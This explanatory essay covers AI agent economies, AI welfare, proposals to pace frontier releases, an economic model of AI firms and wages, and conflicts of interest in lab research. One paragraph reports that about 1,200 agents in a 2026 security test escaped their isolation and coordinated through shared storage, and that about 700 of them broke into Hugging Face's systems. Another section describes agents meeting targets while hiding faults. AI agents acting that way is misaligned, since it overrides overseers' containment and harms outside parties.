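Matt Botvinick's research at Anthropic is about the rule of law, the principle that known laws bind everyone, including the government, and that courts can enforce them. The research was still being planned in March 2026, and agent economies would offer many topics for it.

For example, a woman's AI assistant might book a nonrefundable trip because a travel company's agent told it that refunds were available. That agent got the information from a third agent, which had misread the hotel's rules. The woman, the travel company, the hotel and the developers of the three models could all say that somebody else was at fault. Even if every model worked as well as its developer had promised, the way the companies connected them could have caused the mistake.

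Neely, who advises companies on AI governance, thinks responsibility in a network of agents should depend on how they are connected. He accepts Bratton and colleagues' view that a person, an AI or a group could fill a role in the network equally well, but argues that a named person has to own the whole system and answer for what it does. This would work well inside one company, but it is less clear who would own a market of agents from a thousand companies, which nobody designed as a whole.

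Tomašev and colleagues propose that AI agents carry digital certificates that others can check. For example, a marketplace might certify that a seller's agent had completed 500 sales honestly, and a buyer's agent would verify the certificate before trading with the seller's agent. Regulators could revoke certificates, and the law could forbid trade with unregistered agents. Because there would be too many transactions for people to follow, other AI agents would do much of the monitoring.

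Revoking a certificate is a weak punishment if the owner can simply start a new copy of the agent, so an agent's record has to be tied to the person or company behind it. The same problem affects any scheme that gives everyone an equal share, because one person could pretend to be many. Tomašev and colleagues discuss several ways to prove that an account belongs to a unique human being. In one system, verified people vouch for others, and another scans the iris. Iris scans are harder to cheat than vouching, but many people may not want to give a company a scan of their eyes to receive a public benefit.

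Iason Gabriel, who co-wrote *Virtual Agent Economies*, has also worked on whose interests an agent should serve. He is a political philosopher who leads a Google DeepMind team studying AGI's effects on the economy, politics and society, according to 虎嗅网's *伊阿宋·加布里埃尔* (2026), a Chinese version of a Guardian profile. In his view, alignment involves the AI system, its user, its developer and society. An assistant that got a cheaper room by inventing a rival offer would serve its user well but still be misaligned, because a market full of lying agents would leave everyone worse off.

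Gabriel argued in 2020 that choosing an AI's values is as much a political question as a technical one, because people in a free society will keep disagreeing about them. He didn't think developers should look for one correct set of values. His view fits well with the rule of law, which lets people who disagree live under the same rules. It also means that a lab can't settle these questions alone.

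### Whether AI systems could have interests of their own

Proving that an account belongs to a human makes sense only if humans are the ones who should get a share. Researchers at Google DeepMind disagree about whether AI could ever be conscious. Lerchner argues that no computer system will be, while Gabriel is agnostic. The title of Baird's (2026) Guardian profile, *‘There’s this deep mystery of what, actually, is this thing?’*, reflects this uncertainty.

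People planning a world after AGI could do serious harm by wrongly assuming either that AI systems can suffer or that they can't. If the systems can suffer, a company running a million copies could unknowingly do enormous harm. If they can't, laws to protect them would needlessly hold back medical research and other useful work. Asking the systems wouldn't settle the question, because they learn from human writing how conscious beings describe themselves.

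AIs can also be copied, so if the law gave every conscious AI a vote, whoever could afford the most computers could win an election by starting more copies. A country might therefore decide that an AI deserved protection from cruelty but not a vote or an equal share of income. People already treat animals in roughly this way, though an AI, unlike an animal, could ask for more rights.

Some legal questions don't depend on whether AI is conscious. Companies own property and sign contracts, though nobody thinks they are conscious. Letting an AI own property could be good or bad for the economy whether or not the AI is conscious. A law against deleting an AI would be much harder to justify without some view about its consciousness. Gabriel points out that AI fits none of the familiar models because it is not a person, a company or a state. A court can question or punish the people behind a company,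 but an independent AI might have nobody behind it.

Anthropic has taken some precautions without waiting for an answer. It started a research programme on the welfare of AI models in April 2025, and that August it gave two of its models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations. Little is lost by such a precaution if the models turn out to have no interests. Google tells its models not to pretend to be human, 虎嗅网 reports. Gabriel's team warned early on that fluent language leads users to treat a model as a person without realising it. The rule helps people avoid this common error, and it would be just as necessary if a future AI turned out to be conscious.

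### How much time a slowdown would give institutions

Courts, legislatures and voters will need years to settle questions like these. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the AI industry must slow its releases of frontier models, though he did not want a pause. Within days Legg called the idea "interesting directionally" and "worth considering", Constantin reported. According to 24matins' *Google DeepMind lance un institut dédié aux enjeux de l’AGI* (2026), proposals in the DeepMind Institute's first essays included independent tests and, if necessary, a coordinated slowdown of the most advanced models.

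Amodei gave details in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block risky training. A lab would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors.

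The effect of the wait would depend on how often it applied. If labs produced a much stronger model every six months, four generations would take two years without a wait. They would take three years with a 90-day wait after each, and about two years and eight months with a 60-day wait. The waits would add less time if labs could do other useful work during them.

Ninety days is long enough for outside experts to test a model, and perhaps for hospitals and banks to repair the security flaws it can find, but too short to pass a new tax or negotiate a treaty. An extra year might be enough to repair the systems that deliver benefits and to set up a register of AI agents, though not to repeat OpenResearch's three-year cash trial.

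The wait would also leave existing models on sale, so companies could go on replacing clerks and adding agents to their markets while the labs held back the next generation. Amodei's proposal is therefore better suited to the dangers of recursive improvement than to the loss of jobs. A government that wanted to give workers more time to adjust would need something like the rules on the pace of displacement that Anthropic proposed in June.

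Other countries might not wait. Manyika told Curi that he didn't know how to think about safety "on a country-by-country basis", because people everywhere will use the technology. If American labs were six months ahead of their foreign rivals and only the Americans paused, two 90-day waits would use up the lead. The American government would then have to choose between dropping the rule and letting other countries go first, unless it had used the time to reach an agreement with them.

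## A model of when AI changes firms and wages, November 2026

How long institutions have to adapt depends on when AI starts to change the economy. So far it has changed the economy much less than its test scores would suggest. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) attributes this gap to how badly AI agents still work together. AI systems match or beat people at many individual tasks, but most goods and services come from organisations.

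The paper is dated 31 October 2026, and *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* (2026) is a shorter version for the DeepMind Institute. On 5 November Imas described it as the first in a series from his group at Google DeepMind. The three economists and computer scientists stress that their results follow from assumptions and are not forecasts.

The model treats AI differently from earlier machines in several ways. Skilled people are scarce, but a company can run as many copies of an AI as it is willing to pay for. Unlike people, copies of one AI all have the same strengths. AI agents could also form a company with no people in it.

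### Why two weak workers can make a strong team

The paper's main example is an economy of 14 people, each with two skills and an ability to coordinate with others:

| | Number | Coding | Writing | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coders | 6 | 9 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Writers | 6 | 1 | 9 | 0.75 |
| Coordinators | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |

A product needs both code and writing, so a firm that is bad at either will struggle. The model captures this with the harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays low if one of the numbers is low:

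competence = 2 ÷ (1 ÷ coding + 1 ÷ writing)

A coder or a writer working alone has a competence of 2 ÷ (1/9 + 1/1), or 1.8. A firm with equal numbers of both has an average skill of 5 in each task, so its competence is 2 ÷ (1/5 + 1/5), or 5. Working together nearly triples their competence without changing anyone's individual skills.

Imas and colleagues call this mosaic intelligence. An AI that scored 4 at both tasks would have more than twice the competence of any of the 14 people and would rank first in a test against individuals. But a team of coders and writers would still beat it if the AI coordinated no better than they do. This is part of the paper's explanation for why rapid gains on tests have changed so little.

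### What limits the size of a firm

If teams are so productive, one giant firm might be expected to employ everyone. The economist Ronald Coase asked in 1937 why this doesn't happen. In the model, a growing firm gains from dividing up the work but loses from the difficulty of keeping everyone coordinated:

output per worker = competence × e^(φm ÷ (1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(y* − 1)

Here m is the number of workers, y* is their average coordination, and φ sets how much the firm gains from dividing up the work. In the example φ is 1.75. The middle term rises quickly in a small firm and then levels off. The last term shrinks as the firm grows, provided y* is below 1, because people spend more time in meetings and lose information when they hand work over. Output per worker is highest when the size of the firm is:

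m* = φ ÷ (1 − y*) − 1

For coders and writers this gives 1.75 ÷ 0.25 − 1, or 6. The formula also gives the output per worker of firms with a competence of 5 and different levels of coordination:

| Workers | Coordination 0.75 | Coordination 0.95 | Coordination 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1 | 11.6 | 12.4 |
| 6 | 13.8 | 20.3 | 24.7 |
| 34 | 11.3 | 22.9 | 32.7 |
| 1,000 | 5.1 | 20.3 | 40.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9 | 14.4 | 57.4 |

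Doubling everyone's skills would double every number in the table, but the best firm sizes would still be 6 and 34. Better coordination makes the best size larger. When coordination is above 1, there is no best size, because bigger firms always produce more per worker. Imas and colleagues call AI that passes this point supercooperative.

They give reasons why AI might pass it when people can't. Copies of a model can hand over all their work in progress without summarising it, and they needn't compete with one another for promotion. Experiments are needed to find out whether AI will pass it.

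Coordination also explains the pay of the two coordinators, who are bad at both tasks. One of them would earn 0.70 working alone, where 1 is the cost of running one copy of an AI. Working with three coders and three writers, she makes all six more productive. Hiring both coordinators raises the economy's output from 165.3 to 182.0 units. At a price of 0.30 per unit, the extra output is worth about 2.5 per coordinator. Each coordinator earns 2.41, compared with 4.15 for each coder or writer.

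### Four kinds of AI

Firms in the example can sell in two markets. Buyers in the large one will take any amount at 0.30 per unit. In the small one, the price falls as firms sell more, and reaches zero at 200 units. An AI copy costs 1, and nobody will work for less than 0.25, the value of staying at home.

Imas and colleagues then add four kinds of AI. In the table, "specialists" are the coders and writers.

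| | No AI | Minimal AGI | Supercompetent AI | Supercooperative AI | ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's skill at each task | – | 1.69 | 12 | 1.69 | 12 |
| AI's coordination | – | 0.78 | 0.78 | 1.60 | 1.05 |
| AI firms in the large market | – | About 7 copies | About 7 copies | One giant firm | One giant firm |
| Specialist's pay | 4.15 | 2.90 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Coordinator's pay | 2.41 | 1.30 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
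| Specialists with jobs, of 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Coordinators with jobs, of 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | About 1 | 0 |

Minimal AGI matches the average person both at working alone and at coordinating with others. A copy in a firm of seven produces about 4.9 units, compared with 13 for a member of a human team. But copies are cheap, and companies can keep adding firms of seven. Competition lowers the price in the large market from 0.30 to 0.20, and human pay falls with it.

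Supercompetent AI is better than every person at both tasks but coordinates no better than before. A copy now produces 35 units, but the best AI firm still has about seven copies. Coordinators earn more than specialists for the first time. A coordinator's coding and writing are worth 0.08 of an AI copy, and her better coordination adds another 0.39 by raising the output of the very productive copies around her. The specialists move to the small market and form their own firms there.

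Supercooperative AI is no more skilled than minimal AGI, but its coordination is above 1. In the large market, one AI firm grows without limit and its cost per unit falls towards zero. The small market can't absorb that much output, so human-only firms survive there, along with one firm that uses both people and AI. About half of the coordinators' work disappears because AI coordinates better than they do.

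Although ASI is better at everything, all the specialists in the small market still have jobs, because they will work for 0.27 when an AI copy costs 1. The threshold for ASI is lower here than in *From AGI to ASI*, and the example covers only AI just past it. Imas and colleagues don't consider what happens to human jobs if AI keeps improving.

In the general version of the model, larger firms gain more from good coordination. If AI coordinates better than people, a growing firm therefore replaces people with AI, which makes further growth worthwhile. If people coordinate better, the effect can reverse and hold growth back.

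Firm size could fall, rise and fall again as AI improves. Skilled agents first let a manager do more with fewer people. If AI then becomes supercooperative, giant firms take over the large markets. If coordination improves further, a giant firm needs fewer agents to meet demand.

### How pay can fall before jobs do

Minimal AGI cuts specialists' pay by 30 percent and coordinators' pay by 46 percent, but nobody loses a job. The 14 people were well paid because good teams were scarce and buyers wanted more than those teams could produce. AI ends that scarcity, but people keep working because they still earn 2.90 or 1.30, far more than the 0.25 they would get by staying at home. Imas concludes from results like this that AI will probably affect wages before it affects employment or market structure.

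How much this would hurt depends on what people buy. In the large market, a specialist's pay bought 13.8 units of the product before AI. It buys 14.4 with minimal AGI and 13.9 with supercompetent AI, because the product is so much cheaper. The specialist would be poorer only when buying things that AI hasn't made cheaper, such as a flat in a popular city. The model has no housing market, so it can't show the size of that loss.

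Jobs can still disappear, gradually or all at once. Imas and colleagues illustrate this by raising the value of staying at home from 0.25 to 1, the same as the cost of an AI copy.

In the gradual case, AI already coordinates very well, at 0.96, and its skill rises from 3 to 3.4. One firm in the small market employs both people and AI. It has work for 4.6 specialists when AI's skill is 3, for 2.4 when it is 3.15, and for none once it reaches about 3.30. Pay stays at 1 throughout, so the decline in work would not show up in wage data.

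In the sudden case, AI's skill stays at 4 and its coordination improves from 0.80. All 12 specialists keep their jobs until coordination reaches 0.852, and then all of them lose their jobs because a firm of about 11 AI copies becomes cheaper than a human team, despite being less skilled. People and AI worked in separate firms, so the human firms all close at once instead of shrinking. Falling wages are the warning in this case. Specialists earn 14 percent more than the value of staying at home when AI's coordination is 0.80, and this premium is gone by the time they lose their jobs.

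An economy could also shift from one pattern to the other. Unemployment would rise slowly for a while and then jump, and the slow rise would give little indication of when the jump would come.

Being worse than AI at every task doesn't necessarily cost people their jobs. In a version of the model where workers can divide their time between tasks, companies stop hiring people when:

(human skill ÷ AI skill) + (human coordination − AI coordination) × ln(1 + m*) ≤ value of staying at home ÷ cost of an AI copy

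The skill ratio compares people with AI at the task where people do best relative to AI, and m* is the best size of an AI-only firm. In the paper's example, AI is twice as productive as people at every task, human coordination is 0.95, and the right-hand side is 0.6. If AI's coordination is 0.80, the left side is 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.92, or 0.64, and people keep their jobs. If AI's coordination improves to 0.90 while its skill at every task stays the same, the left side falls to 0.58 and people lose their jobs.

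### Which results depend on the assumptions

Imas and colleagues describe their output formula as a little "ad hoc". They prove the main results for a much wider class of formulas, including that large markets become concentrated once AI is supercooperative. They don't show that the particular wages and firm sizes hold for this wider class. They checked those values numerically rather than proving them, using calculations that allow fractions of a firm.

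The strength of human teams in this example depends on using the harmonic mean. With an ordinary average, a lone coder would score 5, as much as a balanced team, and the example would no longer show mosaic intelligence. The harmonic mean is reasonable for work in which one bad part spoils the whole, such as a program nobody can understand, but less so where a customer can buy the parts separately.

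The example also depends on all the AI copies being identical. If a lab trained one model to score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and another to do the reverse, the two could form the same kind of team as the people. Companies already combine different models, so human teams may have less of an advantage than the example suggests.

In the model, the price of an AI copy never rises, however many firms want one. In reality, demand could push up the price of computing power, as it already has for the H100 chip. If a copy of minimal AGI cost 1.5 instead of 1, firms made up only of AI would need slightly more than 0.30 per unit to break even. They couldn't undercut the old price, and human pay would fall much less.

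The model also assumes that firms break even because a rival could replace any that charged too much. Buyers therefore receive most of the savings, even from a giant firm. In practice, the owners of such a firm might face no serious rival and keep the savings as profit. Imas and colleagues say that regulation, competition between AI providers, limited capacity and rigid contracts would probably stop one firm from taking over a market, but these would not necessarily protect wages.

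Employment in the model depends most on the lowest wage people will accept. The specialists keep their jobs under ASI because they accept 0.27. If they could get 1 by staying at home, as in the examples of job loss, no firm would pay them enough in the last three regimes. A benefit that people lose when they take a job would have the same effect. The specialists' full employment is therefore not very reassuring, since it partly reflects a lack of better options.

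### Whether AI agents still coordinate badly

The paper's explanation of the present depends on AI being bad at teamwork, and much of its evidence comes from 2025. Cemri and colleagues found that groups of agents failed at 41 to 87 percent of tasks because they lost information, worked at cross purposes or didn't check results properly. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents lowered performance by 39 to 70 percent on plans whose steps had to be done in order. In groups without central control, errors grew by as much as 17-fold.

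Those percentages no longer describe current models, but studies from 2026 still find diminishing returns. In June, *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reported that performance rose and then fell as the number of agents grew. The amount of text the agents processed grew with the square of their number, so doubling the agents quadrupled the cost.

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) offers a way to measure one cause, which is that agents often repeat one another's answers. The method uses a small trial to estimate how many members of a group contribute independent evidence. In some groups that number keeps rising as agents join, while in others it reaches a ceiling, after which adding agents wastes money.

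The type of task matters too. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) tested teams of up to 30 agents using 13 models. In a disjunctive task, the team succeeds if one member finds the answer, as with a mathematical proof that anyone can check. In a compensatory task, the team averages its members' judgments, which helps only if the members make different mistakes. All 13 models were open-weight (anyone can download them), so the test left out the strongest commercial systems.

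The paper's best evidence on coordination between AI agents is a remark by Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI. In September, he attributed less than a tenth of recent breakthroughs to such coordination and the rest to single agents working for longer. He also said that agents trained together tend to end up working separately.

Better organisation might change this without better models. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a November study of software development, found that adding a few agents made each one more efficient, but adding many made each one less efficient. Its results suggest that a structured team can reduce the losses. According to the Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds*, Harvard researchers had agents bid for the chance to act and paid them virtual money for useful contributions. The agents gradually took on specialised roles.

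One of the paper's examples of poor coordination can also be read as evidence that AI agents can cooperate. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another during a security test found a shared storage area and turned it into a message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages, many based on false beliefs about how the test was scored, and about 700 of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An employer would call the result a failure, since the agents did not complete their assigned task and hundreds of them organised a joint operation that nobody had asked for.

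In the most direct measurement the paper cites, Ord estimates that a team's output grows with the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68, so doubling the team raises output by about 40 to 60 percent. Supercooperative AI would need a power above 1, so it looks some way off. The estimate leaves out the value of finishing sooner, which is often the reason for using many agents. AI can also displace people with a power below 1, as in the example of sudden job loss, where 0.852 was enough.

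Imas and colleagues want new tests that add identical copies of an AI, give each the same computing power, and record how output changes. They also want data on how much companies spend on AI compared with wages. Most existing tests score one system at a time and would miss a small improvement in coordination that set off a large change in an industry.

### When human checking is the bottleneck

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, February 2026) gives another explanation for AI's small effects so far, which is that AI can already produce far more than people can check. The cost of automating a task falls as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience. Companies first adopted chatbots, image generators and tools that write short pieces of code because people could judge the results in seconds.

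In an invented example, a lawyer takes five hours to write a contract and charges $200 an hour. An AI writes it for $1, but the lawyer needs an hour to check it, so the cost falls from $1,000 to $201. If the AI were free, the client would save one more dollar. A company can save the other $200 only by skipping the check, and competition gives it a reason to skip it.

Catalini and colleagues sort work by these two costs. The examples in the table are illustrations.

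| | People can afford to check it | Checking costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone: a short program with good tests | Runaway risk zone: an agent that runs a pension fund for 30 years |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone: a handmade chair | Pure tacit zone: choosing which young scientist to support |

In the runaway risk zone, agents produce work that meets every measured target but still isn't what people wanted. Measured output rises while hidden faults build up. Catalini and colleagues call the extreme case a "Hollow Economy". Using AI to check AI may not help, because the checker can have the same blind spots as the system it checks.

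They also expect the supply of human checkers to shrink. People learn to judge work by first doing its routine parts, which are the parts companies automate. Senior staff also record what they know in forms that can train their replacements. A law firm that stopped hiring trainees in 2026 would save money for years before it ran short of experienced lawyers.

Clark, who heads the Anthropic Institute, calls *Some Simple Economics of AGI* "fun" in *Import AI 447* and agrees that societies need to invest in checking. But he suspects that AI wrote parts of it, and thinks the formal theory is there more for show than to support the argument. The paper acknowledges help from four chatbots, and Imas and colleagues also used AI for some of their mathematics, so AI use alone is no reason to prefer one paper. A better reason to prefer theirs is that it works out specific cases that others can recalculate,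 while many of the claims in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* are about quantities nobody has measured, such as the share of AI output that people can verify.

The two accounts overlap, since the agents Cemri and colleagues studied sometimes failed because they didn't check their work. Agents that could reliably check one another would coordinate better and also need less human attention. If they can't, Imas and colleagues expect unreliable teams to lose customers to human firms, while Catalini and colleagues expect companies to use them anyway, because the harm falls on somebody else or appears later. Which account is right probably varies by industry. Customers soon notice when a shop sends the wrong goods, but they might not notice for decades that a pension fund is badly run.

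Catalini and colleagues think one person with AI could soon do the work of a whole start-up, which would favour small firms. Imas and colleagues expect AI to favour small firms only until it becomes supercooperative. Present evidence fits both predictions, because the studies they cite found that start-ups built around AI employ 25 percent fewer people than similar companies and have fewer layers of management.

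Anthropic's study of its own workforce found that people's attention was the limiting factor. This suggests that checking is important, at least inside a company that uses AI heavily.

### What American data showed by December 2026

On 8 December, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reported that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter, the fastest in six years. Output rose while hours worked didn't change. But single quarters are erratic, and over the whole year productivity rose 2.4 percent, close to the average of 2.2 percent since 1947, so this isn't yet the productivity boom that transformative AI would bring.

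Pay has grown more slowly than productivity, as Marketplace's *Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up* (2026) notes. Hourly compensation, including benefits, rose 0.7 percent over the year after inflation. The labour share in the nonfarm business sector fell to 52.7 percent, the lowest since records began in 1947. Korinek and colleagues' scenarios start from a labour share of 60 percent, but they use a different measure, so the two levels aren't comparable.

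U.S. employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, and revisions removed another 78,000 from the previous two months (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). Unemployment still fell to 4.0 percent. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, attributes the drop to people leaving the labour force, which had shrunk by a million in a year. Hourly wages rose 3 percent while prices rose 3.7 percent.

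The model predicts low unemployment, weak pay and a falling labour share for minimal AGI, but several other causes would produce the same pattern. The labour share was falling long before companies used generative AI. High inflation can reduce the value of wages on its own, and CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) linked the weak hiring to inflation and high interest rates. One economist Rainey quotes called the jobs report "awesomely strong", on the grounds that almost everybody who wanted a job had one.

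Comparisons between groups of workers are better evidence than national totals, because inflation and interest rates affect everyone. In the model, a person with the same abilities as an AI earns what a copy of it costs, and each advantage over the AI raises that person's pay. Beginners have the fewest advantages, so their pay should fall first. Studies that Imas and colleagues cite found that employment of junior staff in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 7.7 to 19 percent, and starting wages fell by 4.2 percent. Senior staff kept their jobs and pay. Freelancers, who work without a team, also lost work and income after AI tools arrived.

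Junior employment fell mainly because firms hired fewer juniors, so this is partly an exception to the rule that pay falls before jobs do. An employer may find it easier to leave a post empty than to offer much lower pay for it, and the model doesn't include this. Catalini and colleagues also predicted that there would be fewer junior jobs, because beginners do the work that is easiest to measure and check. The finding supports the view that AI is already affecting some workers, but it doesn't show which account is right.

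The rise in productivity doesn't either. It is a real gain if people checked the additional output and it works, but if some of it is faulty work that nobody checked, it counts as output now and will need repair later. Catalini and colleagues wrote in February that AI would transform the world economy within 12 to 24 months, so their forecast could still come true as late as early 2028.

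## Whether labs can study a future they profit from

Better data on jobs, wages and AI agents could show which account is right, but much of that data belongs to companies that make money from AI, and they also employ many of the people who interpret it. Their researchers know things about AI that nobody else does, but the companies have reasons to prefer some findings to others.

### Why the labs say they should do this research

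Anthropic argues that its institute has "access to information that only the builders of frontier AI systems possess". A lab's staff use new models before the public does. If a model in testing could run a company's payroll without help, the lab's economists might know months before a labour ministry did. A lab can also study how AI affects its own workforce. No outsider could have worked out that Anthropic's agents worked six hours for every hour an employee worked.

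The labs can also put people from different fields on one team. Anthropic's institute employs machine learning engineers, economists and social scientists. Botvinick, who leads its work on the rule of law, is a fellow at Yale Law School and a former professor of neural computation. OpenAI brings in outside economists, including Annie Liang of Northwestern University, part-time to lead their own projects. OpenAI's *The AI jobs transition framework* describes the company's role as finding out where the economy is already changing and sharing the data widely, so that workers, companies and governments can act on it.

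This argument is strongest for measurement and recursive improvement. Nobody outside a lab can tell how much of its research is already done by AI unless the lab discloses it. The argument is weaker for questions about the decades after AGI. Testing an unreleased model won't show who should own capital or whether voters will keep their influence. Kulveit and colleagues wrote about those questions without working at a frontier lab.

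### Why their findings might still mislead

The labs' conflict of interest can bias their research in two directions. A company that fears regulation might want to play down job losses, while one raising money might want investors to believe that AI will soon do most paid work. The extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues published includes mass unemployment among cognitive workers, which is unwelcome news from a company that sells AI, but it also includes growth of 15 percent a year, which reflects well on its product. Publishing the scenario is therefore weaker evidence of candour than it may look.

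A lab can also mislead people by publishing only some of its findings, even if everything it publishes is accurate. Suppose its economists study ten occupations of equal size. Employment has risen by 4 percent in five of them and fallen by 10 percent in the other five, so employment across all ten has fallen by 3 percent. If the lab publishes only the five studies that found growth, readers will see a rise of 4 percent.

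Another complaint is that labs treat the arrival of AGI as settled. The DeepMind Institute introduces itself with the words "As we near AGI". OpenAI's jobs framework calls the economic transition "a force we can shape", but one of its proposals for helping is to keep deploying more advanced models. Assuming AGI will arrive is reasonable in research, and Korinek did so in 2024, before he joined a lab. In a company's policy document, the same assumption moves the debate away from whether and how fast to build AGI, which the company controls, and towards how everybody else should adapt.

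### Critics of OpenAI's April paper

OpenAI's proposals for a wealth fund and a shorter working week drew this kind of criticism on the day they came out. Goldman (2026) collected four reactions for Fortune in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, called OpenAI "the most interested party in how this conversation turns out". She didn't think this was a reason to dismiss the paper, and she agreed that governments were behind, but she wanted to make sure the company that started the conversation didn't also finish it.

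Soribel Feliz, a former adviser to the US Senate, said most of the ideas were old. She had handwritten notes on them from nine Senate forums on AI in 2023 and 2024. In her view the ideas weren't wrong, but nobody had built the mechanisms to carry them out.

Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, was the harshest critic. In a post on X that Goldman quotes, he argued that such large changes to society won't happen without heavy political work. On that reading, he wrote, the paper was "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". He would rather the AI industry spent its lobbying money and skill on getting the policies adopted.

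Leicht's charge depends on how OpenAI uses its political influence, and Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, offered some evidence. He thought the paper was a real improvement on earlier ones and liked its suggestions on auditing and incident reporting. But Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is the biggest donor to Leading the Future, a political group that has campaigned against Alex Bores, the main sponsor of New York's AI safety law. Calvin said the group was attacking politicians for policies that OpenAI now endorsed. He isn't neutral, since he also accuses OpenAI of trying to intimidate Encode.

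Goldman's article contains no reply from OpenAI. Adrian Ecoffet, the research scientist who led the project, came closest to defending it in The Deep View's *Inside OpenAI's case for an AI New Deal*, where he said that about three dozen OpenAI researchers had formed working groups and produced the paper with the policy team. Goldman attributes the writing to the company's global affairs team. Both accounts could be true, and if so many researchers took part, the paper was probably more than a publicity exercise. But their involvement doesn't answer Leicht's question about what the company would do next. Saunders reported in the April 2026 newsletter *AI Politics 13* that an OpenAI spokesperson declined to give examples of legislation the company supported.

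### The economists who left OpenAI

Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, left OpenAI in September 2025. In a farewell message, he wrote that his team was torn between doing serious research and serving as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. At least one other member of the team had left in the months before. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* says OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing some findings, such as data on the jobs AI might replace. Both articles rely on reporting by WIRED, which spoke to unnamed sources, so they don't confirm each other.

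Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in a message to staff. He argued that a company that releases AI should build solutions as well as point out problems.

A second set of claims appeared in the New York Times in April 2026. Saunders summarises the article, in which unnamed sources told the reporter Jasmine Sun that Chris Lehane, who heads OpenAI's global affairs, had stopped or sidelined five research projects:

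- AI's effects on the environment
- the gap between men's and women's use of ChatGPT
- the gap between cities and the countryside
- how ChatGPT influences people's choice of career
- long-run economic forecasts

Lehane told Sun on the record, "We want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics." He didn't deny that some research had lost priority. The sources described a stricter rule, under which OpenAI would publish nothing about a problem until it had a solution.

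Saunders treats this as suppression, which the evidence doesn't fully support. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how far the five projects got or what they would have found. Dropping a study is also different from hiding a finished one, and he concedes that economists could reasonably doubt the value of long-run forecasts about such a new technology. But WIRED and later the New York Times described the same preference, and two senior executives defended it instead of denying it. The general pattern is therefore credible, though the details of each project are uncertain.

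The rule is easier to defend for a company than for a research team. If a study found that ChatGPT steered young people towards jobs that AI was about to take, schools and parents would learn about it only after OpenAI had a remedy, and nobody else could look for one in the meantime.

Anthropic has published some findings that could embarrass it. Saunders cites a paper on users who let Claude make personal decisions and later regretted them. In an experiment, junior engineers who used Claude Code did not finish their tasks much faster, and they understood the work less well. Such results are better evidence of candour than a dramatic forecast, because they describe harm from a product already on sale. But Anthropic is also selective about what it publishes, and the results of an internal employee survey became public in April only through a leak.

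A safety researcher named Sharma also resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, writing that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" (CNN, 2026). He didn't say why he was leaving, so his departure is weak evidence about freedom to publish. Anthropic thanked him and noted that he had not been its head of safety.

### Who can hold back a paper

None of the three labs has published a full set of rules for its post-AGI research. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had added internal reviews and was holding back some "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. The DeepMind Institute's home page has no information about who approves its essays or whether such delays apply to them.

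| Lab | What it tells readers | Who can stop or delay a paper |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Institute essays reflect their authors' ideas and are not Google's official view | Internal reviewers, for the lab's papers; unclear for the institute's essays |
| Anthropic | The institute will report "candidly"; working papers give their authors' views | Not stated |
| OpenAI | The company shares economic data widely | Lehane, according to unnamed sources |

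A disclaimer may give employees more room to speculate, but readers can't tell from it whether a manager removed a paragraph or rejected another paper. Readers can't check Anthropic's broader promise of candour without knowing which studies the institute started.

Drug companies had a similar problem. Saunders points out that for decades they didn't publish failed clinical trials. Reforms then forced them to disclose more, though he says compliance is still partial. AI labs could keep a public list of studies, adding each one when it starts and explaining why any stopped. Such a list would have shown whether OpenAI's five projects existed and when they ended, but it wouldn't cover questions a lab never chose to study.

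### What RAND's players could not do

Outsiders can choose those questions. RAND, an American non-profit research institution, used its own money to run 26 games about economic disruption after AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma et al., 2026) reports on them. Between April 2025 and May 2026, people from government, business and civil society played one of two scenarios, "Economic Crisis" or "Business and Civil Society".

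These are tabletop games, in which players discuss what they would do in an imagined crisis. An earlier RAND report describes national security games in which players act as the president's senior security advisers, discuss options that their staffs present, and recommend a response. Girven, who helps run the games, says the goal is to prepare for AGI rather than predict it. The researchers record hesitation as well as decisions, because hesitation can show that nobody has a plan.

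In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers very quickly and overwhelm existing safety nets. Sytsma and colleagues conclude that the disruption could outpace "every tool the government currently has to respond". Players thought governments needed new capabilities and plans prepared in advance, in case the economy, public trust and technical control of AI all failed at once.

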